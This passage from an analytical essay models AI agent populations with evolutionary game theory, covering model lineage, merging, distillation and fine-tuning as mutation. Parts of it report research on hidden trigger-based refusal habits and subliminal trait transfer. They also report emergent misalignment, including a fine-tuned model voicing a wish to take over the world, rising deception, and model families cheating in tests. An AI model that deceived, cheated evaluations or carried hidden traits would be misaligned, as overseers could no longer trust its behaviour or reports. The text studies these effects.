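The evidence is mixed on whether a model family should count as one unit. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product labels with 21 combinations of model and prompt, measured an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. But the study of rough estimates could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that family doesn't simply explain the errors its ten judges shared. The case for counting copies of the same weights as one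 unit is much stronger.

In these experiments every model answered the same question, whereas deployed instances mostly work on different ones. Their outcomes are therefore less closely linked than 0.906 suggests, except when they all face the same problem, such as a new scam that the model fails to recognise. Many identical copies then provide little of the hedge in the Brennan-Lo model, because copies that nearly always give the same answer are close to the case in the top row of the table. A developer who wanted the hedge would need real variety. In *SynthAVE*, adding another prompt to the panel helped much less than adding another model family.

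### When copies meet copies

Copying can also change who plays against whom. Take a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up c points so that the other gains b points, with b larger than c. Cooperators do this and defectors don't. Under random matching, defectors earn more on average than cooperators, whatever the mix of the two.

Now suppose that with probability r an agent meets another agent of its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. If cooperators have a share x, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs are:

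- cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c
- defector: b(1 − r)x

The difference is rb − c, so cooperation spreads if rb > c, however common it already is. With b = 3 and c = 1, r has to exceed one third. Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain help between relatives, has the same form.

The quantity r, called assortment, is the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the chance that a defector meets one. It is easy to confuse with market share. If 90% of all agents cooperate and they meet at random, both chances are 0.9 and r is zero. Cooperators then earn 1.7 and defectors 2.7, so cooperation declines even though cooperators usually meet each other. If only 10% cooperate but r is 0.5, cooperators earn 0.65 and defectors 0.15, so cooperation grows. A model's dominance therefore doesn't by itself make cooperation more stable. Its copies have to meet each other more often than they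 would at random, for example because a marketplace connects a vendor's customers with one another first.

Sharing weights is also different from sharing a strategy, since two customers can give the same model opposite instructions. Suppose a marketplace pairs instances of the same model half the time and otherwise pairs instances at random. Suppose also that in 60% of same-model pairs the two copies are certain to share a strategy, and in the rest they are no more likely to share one than strangers are. Then r is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, just below the one-third needed for cooperation.

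Assortment is highest inside a swarm, where an agent starts copies of itself to split up a job. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that creates seventeen copies to speed up an internet connection. The copies work for one user, who keeps or drops the whole group, so selection does not depend on which copy bears a cost and which gets the benefit. Their teamwork therefore should not be counted as cooperation that evolved between players. *The Pando Problem* makes the same point by asking readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and try to make their hands fence against each other. It is very hard to have a real fight this way, and a two-player game-theoretic analysis would misdescribe what happens.

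Market share does matter if agents can recognise their own type. Under random matching, agents that cooperate only with each other earn x(b − c), where x is their share of the population, while defectors earn nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, this advantage is 0.02 when the cooperators are 1% of the population and 1 when they are half of it. But the agents would have to recognise each other's strategy. If they only check which model the other agent runs on, a customer can instruct that model to defect and collect benefits without providing any.

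### A million instances under a few decisions

In the Moran process, a neutral new type that starts with one of N individuals has a 1/N chance of taking over. This result assumes that individuals change one at a time, but a developer who updates a hosted model can change all its copies at once. Suppose ten developers run 100,000 instances each, and each developer keeps all of its instances on one type. A new type then appears in all of one developer's instances together and spreads when other developers copy it. N therefore counts the ten developers rather than the one million instances, and a neutral new type takes over with probability 1/10.

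Part of this increase from one in a million comes simply from the new type's large starting share. To separate the two effects, compare a type that starts in one of the ten lineages with one that starts in 100,000 instances which then reproduce separately. The Moran formula gives these chances of taking over:

| Fitness of the new type | One instance in a million | 100,000 separate instances in a million | One lineage in ten |
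|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | practically 0 | practically 0 | 5.9% |
| Equal | 0.0001% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% higher | 9.1% | practically 100% | 14.8% |

If the instances reproduce separately, a 10% difference in fitness determines which type wins once the type makes up a tenth of the population. If there are only ten lineages, the fitter type usually fails to take over, and the less fit one sometimes does. Biologists measure this with the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as in the real one. Here it is ten, so a forecast that the fitter type will win is much less certain than it would be with a million separate instances.

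Developers are rarely the same size. Suppose four of them have 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of the instances, these shares stay fixed, and developers copy one another in proportion to size. A neutral new type then takes over with a probability equal to its developer's share. If new types arise in proportion to the number of instances, the average chance of takeover is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36, the same as it would be with about 2.8 lineages of equal size.

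The number of separate decisions also depends on the trait. When a company offers a model only through its own servers, it alone decides whether to change a tendency that comes from the weights, for all instances at once, but thousands of customers each decide what bargaining instructions to put in their own system prompts. With open-weight models, many people make decisions about the weights too. For example, anyone who has downloaded a Qwen model can keep running it or fine-tune it, whatever Alibaba does next.

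## What a successor model inherits

Many open-weight models have a large number of descendants. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, revised in November 2026, cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models alone. Whether a strategy spreads through such a family depends on how much of it reaches each descendant. The replicator equation assumes that all of it does. For AI models, that depends on the route:

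| Route | What passes on | How faithfully | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Every learned number | Exactly | One |
| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, as a starting point | Less with each generation | One |
| Merging | A mixture of several sets of weights | Each parent's changes at reduced strength | Two or more |
| Training on outputs | Behaviour that appears in the outputs, and sometimes hidden traits | Common behaviour well, rare behaviour poorly | One or more teachers, plus the source of the weights |
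| Copying prompts or memory | Text | The text exactly, its effect only on the same model | Any number |

### Exact copies

The replicator equation assumes that offspring copy their parent, so it fits exactly copied agents better than it fits most animals. An animal with two parents gets half its genes from each, so a combination of genes that worked well in a parent can break up in its young. The assumption holds exactly for a copied agent configuration, which keeps every part of the original, including the odds in a strategy that involves random choices.

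A common near-copy is a quantized model, which stores the weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Of the 18 direct children of one IBM model on Hugging Face, 13 were quantized.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

That count comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models. Each model's page has short metadata labels for things like its licence, languages and task, and one label can name the model it came from. Laufer and colleagues used these parent labels to build family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. They then took the fine-tuning links, about 191,000 parent-child pairs, and compared the wording of the relatives' metadata.

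Relatives were more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were usually more alike than distant ones. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If a trait has two possible values and each child independently departs from its parent's value with probability m, then parent and child differ with probability m, and two siblings differ with probability 2m(1 − m). At m = 0.15, parent and child differ 15% of the time and siblings differ 26% of the time. At m = 0.8, the figures are 80% and 32%. Siblings are more alike than parent and child only when m exceeds one half, meaning that most children of a parent change, and in the same direction.

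Laufer and colleagues found such directions in several traits:

- Licences changed in 15% of inheritances, mostly from commercial or restrictive terms toward permissive or "copyleft" ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence.
- Children listed fewer languages than their parents, and the changes ran strongly toward English.
- The listed task changed in 23% of cases, broadly from extracting features, through translating and generating text, to classification and reinforcement learning.
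- Documentation shrank to about half the parent's length on average, and about 30% of derivatives had text marked as automatically generated.

These traits describe how people publish models. A developer can change a licence without touching the weights, and no label records whether a model cooperates. Siblings may also look alike partly because they share a label naming their common parent, which the parent lacks. The study is good evidence that changes between parent and child can have a strong direction, but it doesn't measure whether models inherit strategies.

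### The trace that fine-tuning leaves

The labels are optional and nobody checks them, so researchers have looked for evidence of descent in the models themselves. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, start from the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the examples it trained on. For a candidate parent f, a model m and a training task, they calculate

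δ(f → m) = the average of (log p_m − log p_f),

where p_m and p_f are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct text, and the average runs over examples of the task. If f is the parent, δ should be clearly positive for one task only, the one m was fine-tuned on. If f is a grandparent, it should be positive for two. If f is a descendant of m, it should be negative for at least one, and if the two models sit on different branches, some values should be positive and others negative. An algorithm then picks the tree that best fits all the pairs together.

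On 25 small trees that the researchers built, this method found the right parent 74% of the time when it used the original training examples, and 56% of the time with new examples of the same tasks. Guessing would be right at most about 17% of the time. The results for older training are more relevant to heredity. With the original examples, the sign of δ revealed a task from an ancestor's training in 22 of 24 cases. With new examples the rate was 46%, no better than a coin toss. The descendants were still familiar with particular texts, but the test did not detect a lasting improvement at the task.

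Weights are much clearer evidence of descent than behaviour. In the same trees, the distances between models' weights were enough to recover every parent-child link, but not to tell which model was the parent. So two models' weights can show that they are clearly related even when the behaviour one learned is hard to find in the other.

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines weights and behaviour in one similarity score. In families of image classifiers, the score was typically about 0.85 between parent and child, 0.55 between grandparent and grandchild, and 0.42 between models three generations apart, compared with less than 0.2 for unrelated models. The decline probably overstates how fast inheritance fades, because the researchers trained the score to separate parents from more distant relatives.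 The method recognised 97% of true relatives in a family of language models based on Llama and 99% in one based on Qwen.

Ogawa and colleagues assume that every model has one parent, that no ancestor is missing, and that the list of training tasks is known. If a company never releases its intermediate versions, some ancestors are missing, so a grandparent looks like a parent and two rounds of change look like one large mutation. Merging models breaks the assumption of a single parent.

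### Merging as recombination

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. If both started from the same base w₀, and fine-tuning added d₁ to one and d₂ to the other, the merged model has the weights

w₀ + ½d₁ + ½d₂.

If a successor model is the average of two parents, each parent's changes survive at half strength. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares this to blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that blending would swamp any rare improvement. For example, one agent might give away 80% of its holdings in a population where everyone else gives 20%. If traits simply average, its children give 50%, its grandchildren 35% and its great-grandchildren 27.5%, so selection would have very little time to act.

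Averaging models' weights doesn't necessarily average their behaviour. When Gilestro merged three language models, each trained on a different kind of puzzle, the merged model beat the best parent on the easier puzzles, scoring 0.87 against 0.81. Biologists attribute the same advantage to recombination, which combines useful traits that arose in separate lineages. On harder puzzles the merged model only matched the best parent, at 0.41, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, a 2025 paper on evolutionary merging, likewise reports that merging works best with diverse parents, and adds a rule for choosing which models to pair.

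But merging can destroy what both parents had. Gilestro taught two models opposite conventions for the same ambiguous request, such as which way to sort a list. On those requests, the merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16, compared with about 0.24 for either parent. Opposite strategies for the same game look like the same kind of conflict, so the child of a cooperator and a defector might play neither strategy, nor anything in between. In another experiment, lineages that had to merge in every generation fell to 27% accuracy after six generations, while lineages that never merged reached 80%.

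The replicator equation attributes each birth to one existing type, so it can't represent a child with two parents or a type that wasn't on the original list. A model with merging needs rules for who merges with whom and what each pair produces. A tree, in which each model has one parent, is still a reasonable approximation for most of Hugging Face, since Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than other derivatives. They left merges out of their comparison of relatives.

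### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can also train a student model on a teacher model's answers, which is called distillation. The student then has two kinds of parent, the model that supplied its starting weights and the model that supplied its training answers. DeepSeek made two such students by training Qwen models on answers from its own R1. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve models that other groups had made by training these students further. Using grammatical patterns alone, its method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve and correctly ruled it out for the two original Qwen models. A family tree based only on weights would place all twelve under Qwen and omit R1.

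The student is trained on only a sample of its teacher's outputs. If a behaviour appears in a share p of those outputs, a sample of n misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A behaviour that appears in one output per thousand therefore has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand. Gilestro shows that repeated training like this follows the same mathematics as genetic drift, the loss of rare variants by chance in small populations. When each image generator was trained only on its predecessor's images, the number of kinds of handwritten digit produced fell from thirty to one within fifteen generations. Adding about 10% real images in each generation preserved all thirty.

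Conditional behaviour is especially easy to lose. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested whether a teacher model's hidden habit of refusing requests that contained a trigger would pass to a student. The habit passed weakly or not at all through sampled text, but could pass substantially when the student also saw the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. By the same reasoning, a model trained on a tit-for-tat player's games may never learn to retaliate if nobody defects in those games.

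### Subliminal learning

Outputs can also carry traits that no reader would find in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model to love owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and train a student from the same base model on the rest, without the prompt. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

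Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point. If the teacher is a slightly altered version of the base model, then imitating any of its outputs pushes a student with the same initial weights in the direction of that alteration, even when the outputs have nothing to do with it. A student with different weights gets no such push. Their own tests found no transfer between different base models, and later experiments mostly agree:

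- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo, a model from another developer, in either direction.
- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher skilled at counting letters answered ordinary instructions. A student with the same base rose from about 27% to 60% accuracy at counting letters, while a student with a different base scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.
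- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different small models, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

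A shared base therefore isn't strictly necessary, but it makes a very large difference.

The training method also affects how strongly a student picks up its teacher's preferences. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, students of a teacher that favored cats named the cat 3% of the time if training could adjust all their weights, and 87% of the time if it adjusted only a very small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect was a quirk of such add-ons. Feng and colleagues showed that more data and other ways of restraining the training also strengthen the effect. Nief and colleagues' finding about context is more relevant to agents. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 98% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, and in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before any training.

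In an evolutionary model, training on another AI model's outputs is therefore a different kind of inheritance within a lineage than outside it. A company that trains its next version on a sibling model's answers may pass on traits that it never chose and can't find by reading the data, while a competitor that trains an unrelated model on the same answers mainly passes on traits that are visible in them.

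### Prompts and memory

Anyone can copy a system prompt or a file of notes perfectly, or assemble one from many sources, but it needs a model to act on it. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compared four models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Llama 3.1 405B most often followed "win-stay, lose-shift", which keeps a move that paid off and changes one that didn't, while Mistral Large spread its play more evenly over several strategies. A prompt moved from one of these models to the other is therefore used by a model with different habits. Similarly, Xu and colleagues write that a business's experience in adapting one model may carry over only partly to another. Copying an agent's memory also passes on what it learned in use, which animals can't do through their genes.

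### When two versions have the same strategy

Sometimes a company trains a new model from scratch and sells it under the old name. The new model may inherit its predecessor's training data, methods and even answers, but not its weights. Laufer and colleagues treat separately trained models of different sizes as unrelated, even when the models share a brand.

A model's family name only weakly predicts its behaviour. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared how often 44 model versions cheated in tests and found that family explained 31% of the variation. All six versions of Kimi, a Chinese model family, cheated in at least 78% of episodes. But Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while the other Claude versions averaged 51%. Since each family has a different developer, the study can't separate the effect of descent from the effect of the developer's habits.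 *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation fell across OpenAI's generations, with rates between 1.5% and 53.7%, and rose across Google's, with rates between 8.3% and 56.8%.

How much imperfect inheritance matters depends on the strategy's advantage. Suppose a share Q of successors keep their parent's strategy, and none of the others adopt it. If the strategy's fitness is f and the average is f̄, its share of the population is multiplied by Qf/f̄ in each generation. A strategy with fitness 20% above average therefore spreads only if more than 83% of successors keep it. If Q is 80%, its share declines despite this advantage.

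A researcher can fairly call exact copies of a whole configuration the same strategy. For anything else, the researcher has to play the old and new versions against the same opponents and check whether the payoffs differ enough to change the prediction. In the three-persona matrix described earlier, an update that moved each payoff by less than 0.05 would still leave the deceptive persona in last place, so the old labels would still work for predicting that deceivers lose. The same update could easily reverse the benevolent persona's tiny lead over the neutral one, so a researcher predicting which of those two does better would have to treat the new version as a new type.

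## Fine-tuning as mutation

An evolutionary model has to specify which strategy a successor plays when it loses its parent's. Biologists usually treat mutations as small, rare and undirected. Fine-tuning can violate all three assumptions, because a developer chooses its goal, can use it to change an agent's behaviour greatly in one step, and can repeat it with every new version.

### The replicator-mutator equation

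The replicator-mutator equation adds changes of type to the replicator equation. In the form given in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022), it is

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ qⱼᵢ − xᵢ f̄,

where qⱼᵢ is the probability that a copy of type j comes out as type i. The sum collects all the new copies of type i, whatever their parents were. The probabilities form a matrix Q with one row for each parent type, and each row adds up to 1. If every copy matches its parent, Q has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the equation reduces to the replicator equation. If many developers fine-tune different agents toward the same goal, one column of Q fills up, because many kinds of parent then produce the same kind of successor.

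Take two types, where A has the higher fitness f_A and B the lower fitness f_B. A share u of A's copies turn into B, and none change back. By the earlier rule for imperfect inheritance, A spreads from rarity only if

u < 1 − f_B/f_A.

With a 20% advantage, the limit is 17%, as before. If the leak u is below the limit, the two types coexist, and B's share of the population is u divided by the limit. A leak of 5% therefore leaves 30% of the population as B. The biologist Steven Frank gives this balance as μ/s, the mutation rate divided by the strength of selection against the mutant, in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*.

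Frank adds that the balance depends on how many times mutation acts between rounds of selection. Suppose customers compare agents once a year, and each fine-tuning in between turns 5% of the A agents into B. A 20% advantage for A makes up for the loss after three rounds of fine-tuning, when 86% of the original A agents are still A, but not after four, when 81% are.

### A small leak between two personas

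In the payoffs that Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured for three personas, the benevolent persona beats the neutral one against every opponent. Without mutation it takes over. Now count payoff as fitness, and suppose that fine-tuning turns a share u of the benevolent agents' copies into neutral agents. Once the deceptive agents have disappeared, let x be the neutral share. The average payoffs are:

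- benevolent: 2.34x + 1.90(1 − x) = 1.90 + 0.44x
- neutral: 2.33x + 1.84(1 − x) = 1.84 + 0.49x

The benevolent agents are ahead by 0.06 − 0.05x. They are ahead of the population average by x times that amount, because only the neutral share pulls the average down. Their own share stops changing when this gain equals what they lose through the leak:

u(1.90 + 0.44x) = x(0.06 − 0.05x).

With u = 0.005, this is a quadratic equation with solutions at x = 0.20 and x = 0.96. The population settles at the first. The second is a tipping point, above which the benevolent agents die out. Other leaks give:

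| Leak per generation | Neutral share where the population settles | Benevolent share needed to avoid dying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7% | any |
| 0.5% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.7% | 33% | 19% |
| 0.8% | 44% | 31% |
| 0.9% | 100% | none is enough |

The two sides of the equation can't balance once u exceeds about 0.83%. At that threshold, the neutral share is 56%, and a slightly larger u eliminates the benevolent persona.

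The last column shows a barrier to invasion that doesn't come from the payoffs alone. Against a neutral population, a benevolent newcomer is only 0.01 points ahead, so a leak above 0.43% cancels its advantage. If a leak of 0.9% has eliminated the benevolent agents, cutting it to 0.6% won't allow a few new ones to spread, even though an established benevolent majority would survive that leak. All these thresholds depend on very small measured differences in payoff, so they show how fragile the result is but are poor estimates of the leak at which it fails.

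The threshold also depends on the baseline, which is the fitness agents have apart from the game. If every agent earned another 10 points a round from other work, the left-hand side would become u(11.90 + 0.44x), and the threshold would fall from 0.83% to 0.15%. If only the part of the payoff above 1 point produced copies, the threshold would rise to 1.6%. A baseline cancels in the replicator equation, but here every new copy may mutate, so a higher baseline means more mutations for the same advantage. The baseline cancels again if developers fine-tune running agents on a schedule independent of copying. The benevolent persona then survives as long as fine-tuning converts less than 1.8% of its agents per unit of time.

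### A losing strategy can still decide the mix

Mutation also keeps bringing back strategies that selection removes. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2011), in *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics*, studied a game with two strategies that do equally well against each other and a third that always does worse than both. Copies mutate with probability μ, and mutants are equally likely to adopt any of the three. As μ approaches zero, so does the third strategy's share. But it still determines the balance between the other two, because one of them may do better against it when they rarely meet.

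In one of their examples, the first strategy earns 0.99 against the losing strategy and the second earns 0.01. With a mutation rate of one in 10,000, the population settles at about 91% of the first strategy and 9% of the second, and swapping the two payoffs reverses those shares. By their formulas, the losing strategy makes up only about 0.03% of the population in either case. It can still affect the shares of the other two this much because they are exactly tied. A modeller who drops the deceptive persona because it always loses should therefore check how closely matched the remaining types are.

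### The error threshold

Biologists call a mutation rate beyond which the fittest type is lost an error threshold. The chemist Manfred Eigen described it in 1971 while studying how early molecules could have copied themselves. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, and natural selection, give a simple version. The fittest sequence has ν digits and reproduces at rate A_m, while all the others reproduce at rate A_k. If a copying process gets each digit right with probability q, the fittest sequence survives only if

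q > (A_k/A_m)^(1/ν).

A string of digits that reproduces five times as fast as the rest can persist with copying errors in up to 7.7% of its digits if it has 20 digits, but only 0.8% if it has 200. By the same arithmetic, a strategy that depends on many learned habits is harder to preserve through fine-tuning than one that depends on a few, at least if each habit can fail separately.

Accounts differ on what happens beyond the threshold. According to *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026), the population loses its information about the fittest type and effectively stops evolving. Tejero and colleagues argue that selection continues but favours a different type. Selection favours the type with the highest product of reproduction rate and copying accuracy, so a type that reproduces slowly can win if mutation harms it less. Biologists call this survival of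 the flattest, after the flat regions of a fitness landscape, where mutations have little effect on fitness.

Tejero and colleagues' argument is the more useful one for AI agents, because some strategies may survive fine-tuning better than others. Suppose agents with strategy A have fitness 1.2 and 75% of their copies keep the strategy, while agents with strategy B have fitness 1.0 and 95% of their copies keep it. The remaining copies become a third type with low fitness and never change back. A's effective fitness is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 and B's is 1.0 × 0.95 = 0.95, so B displaces A despite its lower payoff.

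The standard error threshold should be applied to games with care. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, notes that whether a threshold exists depends on the fitness landscape, and that the theory's conclusions don't apply when fitness depends on how common each type is, as it always does in a game. With fixed fitnesses and one-way mutation away from the fitter type, that type's share shrinks smoothly to zero as the mutation rate rises, whereas in the game the benevolent persona's share drops abruptly from 44% to zero.

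### The Price equation

The replicator-mutator equation requires a list of types, but many traits vary by degree, such as how often an agent cooperates. For these, biologists use an equation by George Price, who also helped to define the ESS. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, counts both among the three lasting contributions that Price made in about seven years of work on evolution. If z is an agent's trait and w the number of copies it leaves, then

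w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The left-hand side is the change in the average trait, multiplied by the average number of copies. The first term on the right is selection, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is transmission bias, the average change in the trait from parent to copy, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves.

Suppose half the agents cooperate in 80% of rounds and leave 3 copies each, and the other half cooperate in 40% and leave 1 copy each. Average cooperation is 60% and w̄ is 2. The selection term is

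(3 × 80 + 1 × 40)/2 − 2 × 60 = 20,

which, divided by w̄, would raise cooperation by 10 points. But suppose a developer also fine-tunes the copies to close deals faster, and this lowers cooperation from 80% to 64% in the first group and has no effect in the second. The transmission term is then

(3 × (−16) + 1 × 0)/2 = −24,

a fall of 12 points. Average cooperation drops from 60% to 58%, even though cooperators left three times as many copies as the others. An observer who averaged the change over parents, without counting their copies, would get a fall of only 8 points and predict that cooperation rises.

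The donor-game experiment could not separate selection from transmission bias. If every agent leaves the same number of copies, the selection term is zero and any change is due to transmission bias. The simulated-market study's condition without selection relies on this logic.

The equation holds for changes of any size, frequency or direction. Frank (2012) describes it as a mathematical equivalence that expresses total change in another form, so it doesn't predict the next generation without a model of w and Δz. Its usual form also assumes that each offspring has exactly one parent, which merging and distillation violate. Borgstede (2023), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, removes this restriction by weighting every link between a source and an outcome. A merged model could then count as half the offspring of each parent. For a distilled model, a researcher would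 have to decide how much weight to give the teacher, and Borgstede acknowledges that such influence is often hard to measure when behaviour spreads by imitation or teaching.

### Learning and selection in one form

Fine-tuning is itself a process of gradual improvement, since training adjusts a model's weights step by step to raise its score. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a common form for such learning and for natural selection:

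Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ is either the list of average traits in a population or the parameters of a single model. The force f measures how steeply performance rises with each trait or parameter, and the metric M sets how far a given force moves them. The bias b covers changes from other sources, and ξ is random noise.

The derivation starts by rewriting the selection term of the Price equation as a variance, M, multiplied by a slope, f. In the example above, each group is 20 points from the average, so the variance of cooperation is 400. Fitness relative to the average is 1.5 in the more cooperative group and 0.5 in the other, so it rises by 0.025 per point of cooperation. The product Mf is 400 × 0.025 = 10 points, the same as before, and b is −12. If the groups did not vary in cooperation, M would be zero and selection would have no effect, whatever the slope.

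Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, updates a single model, so no population supplies the variation. It calculates the slope of performance at the model's current parameters and uses a step size in place of the variance. Training on random batches of examples adds noise. Adam, a widely used refinement, adds momentum from earlier steps as a bias and rescales each parameter's steps using past slopes. Newton's method calculates M from the curvature of the performance function. Frank also fits Bayesian updating into the same form.

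For AI lineages, this lets us write both processes together. Fine-tuning exerts its own force toward whatever the developer rewards, and its result enters the population's equation as bias. Frank had described the same nesting in biology, where selection among the members of a group appears as transmission bias when groups are the units being counted. In the sales example, the 12-point loss of cooperation depends on what closes deals, so nobody could calculate it from the game's payoffs.

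The shared form doesn't imply that training and selection act in the same direction or work by the same mechanism. Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. A researcher still has to measure each term for a given population of agents.

### One edit can change many traits

Invasion analysis normally describes a mutant by its strategy in one game and assumes that nothing else about it has changed. That assumption may not hold for fine-tuned models. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after training on examples of code with security flaws, also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as expressing a wish to take over the world. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented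 as educational.

Biologists call it pleiotropy when one mutation affects several traits. How often fine-tuning does the same depends on the model, the data and the measurement. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that Betley and colleagues' best-known result, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions chosen for showing interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o with a larger test. They also trained each of twelve open-weight models twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant difference in both runs, and three other models showed one in a single run.

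The side effects also came late in training. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill before any misalignment was detectable. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. So a developer has some control over how many traits fine-tuning changes, though perhaps less than these runs suggest. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an appendix of the same study, where early stopping removed the problem in one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

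Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured which traits change. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, including bad financial advice and wrong mathematics, then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training. They scored how far each model moved from its original behaviour towards the worst possible result, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The average was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B.

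Deception rose in every model, though it barely changed in Qwen3.8. Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.079 on average but 0.425 on deception. If it had deceived in half its answers before fine-tuning, that deception score would mean it did so in about 71% afterwards. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could also differ greatly in how they misbehaved. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

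The two studies seem to disagree about the role of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, while Domingues and colleagues found large effects in much smaller ones. Differences in the fine-tuning data probably explain most of this disagreement. Insecure code also had almost no effect on the original eight questions in Domingues and colleagues' models, but other datasets produced large shifts. Some of Ministral's score may also reflect lost ability, because its results on ordinary tests fell by nearly 7 percentage points. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the exact figures could change in a second run.

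These results show that a modeller can't assume fine-tuning changes one trait and leaves the others fixed. They don't show that ordinary fine-tuning makes models misaligned, because Domingues and colleagues chose datasets that cause misalignment, and models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed. A trait may even spread without helping the agents that have it. If fine-tuning makes agents both better at selling and more deceptive, and customers copy them because they sell well, deception covaries positively with copying even though it wins no customers.

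The same fine-tuning also changes some models more than others, and survival of the flattest requires such differences. But it isn't clear that Qwen3.8 is robust in this sense. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have had less effect on it because of its unusual architecture, and a different method could change it more.

### Invasion by designed mutants

An ESS resists rare newcomers wherever they come from, so one established against all possible strategies survives deliberate design.

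Experiments with language models establish something weaker because they test only a few strategies. In the three-persona matrix, an all-benevolent population resists neutral and deceptive newcomers, which earn 1.84 and 1.63 against it, compared with the residents' 1.90. Any strategy that earned more than 1.90 against benevolent agents would invade. Two agents that always try to cooperate average 2.89 in this game, even with 10% of moves flipped, so an agent that could get benevolent opponents to cooperate steadily could earn much more than 1.90. Random mutation might take a long time to produce such an agent, but a developer can search for one.

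Developers can also try again after a failure. Suppose a lone mutant has a 9% chance of taking over, as in the earlier Moran example. If a developer introduces such a mutant up to ten times, each time after the last has died out, the chance that one takes over is 61%. The fixation formula is still correct for each attempt, but it understates the chance that the design eventually takes over.

Frequent mutation in one direction can even carry a population over an invasion barrier without any large release. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting stag spreads only above a share of ¼. Suppose fine-tuning turns a share u of the hare hunters' copies into stag hunters. With x as the share of stag hunters, the replicator-mutator equation becomes

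dx/dt = (1 − x)(4x² − x + u).

If u is 5%, a population that starts with only hare hunters rises to 7% stag hunters and stops there, because selection then removes stag hunters as fast as fine-tuning adds them. If u is above 1/16, or 6.25%, the second bracket is always positive, and stag hunting takes over. Hunting hare is still an ESS by the payoff definition, but that definition covers one small group of newcomers, not a steady supply.

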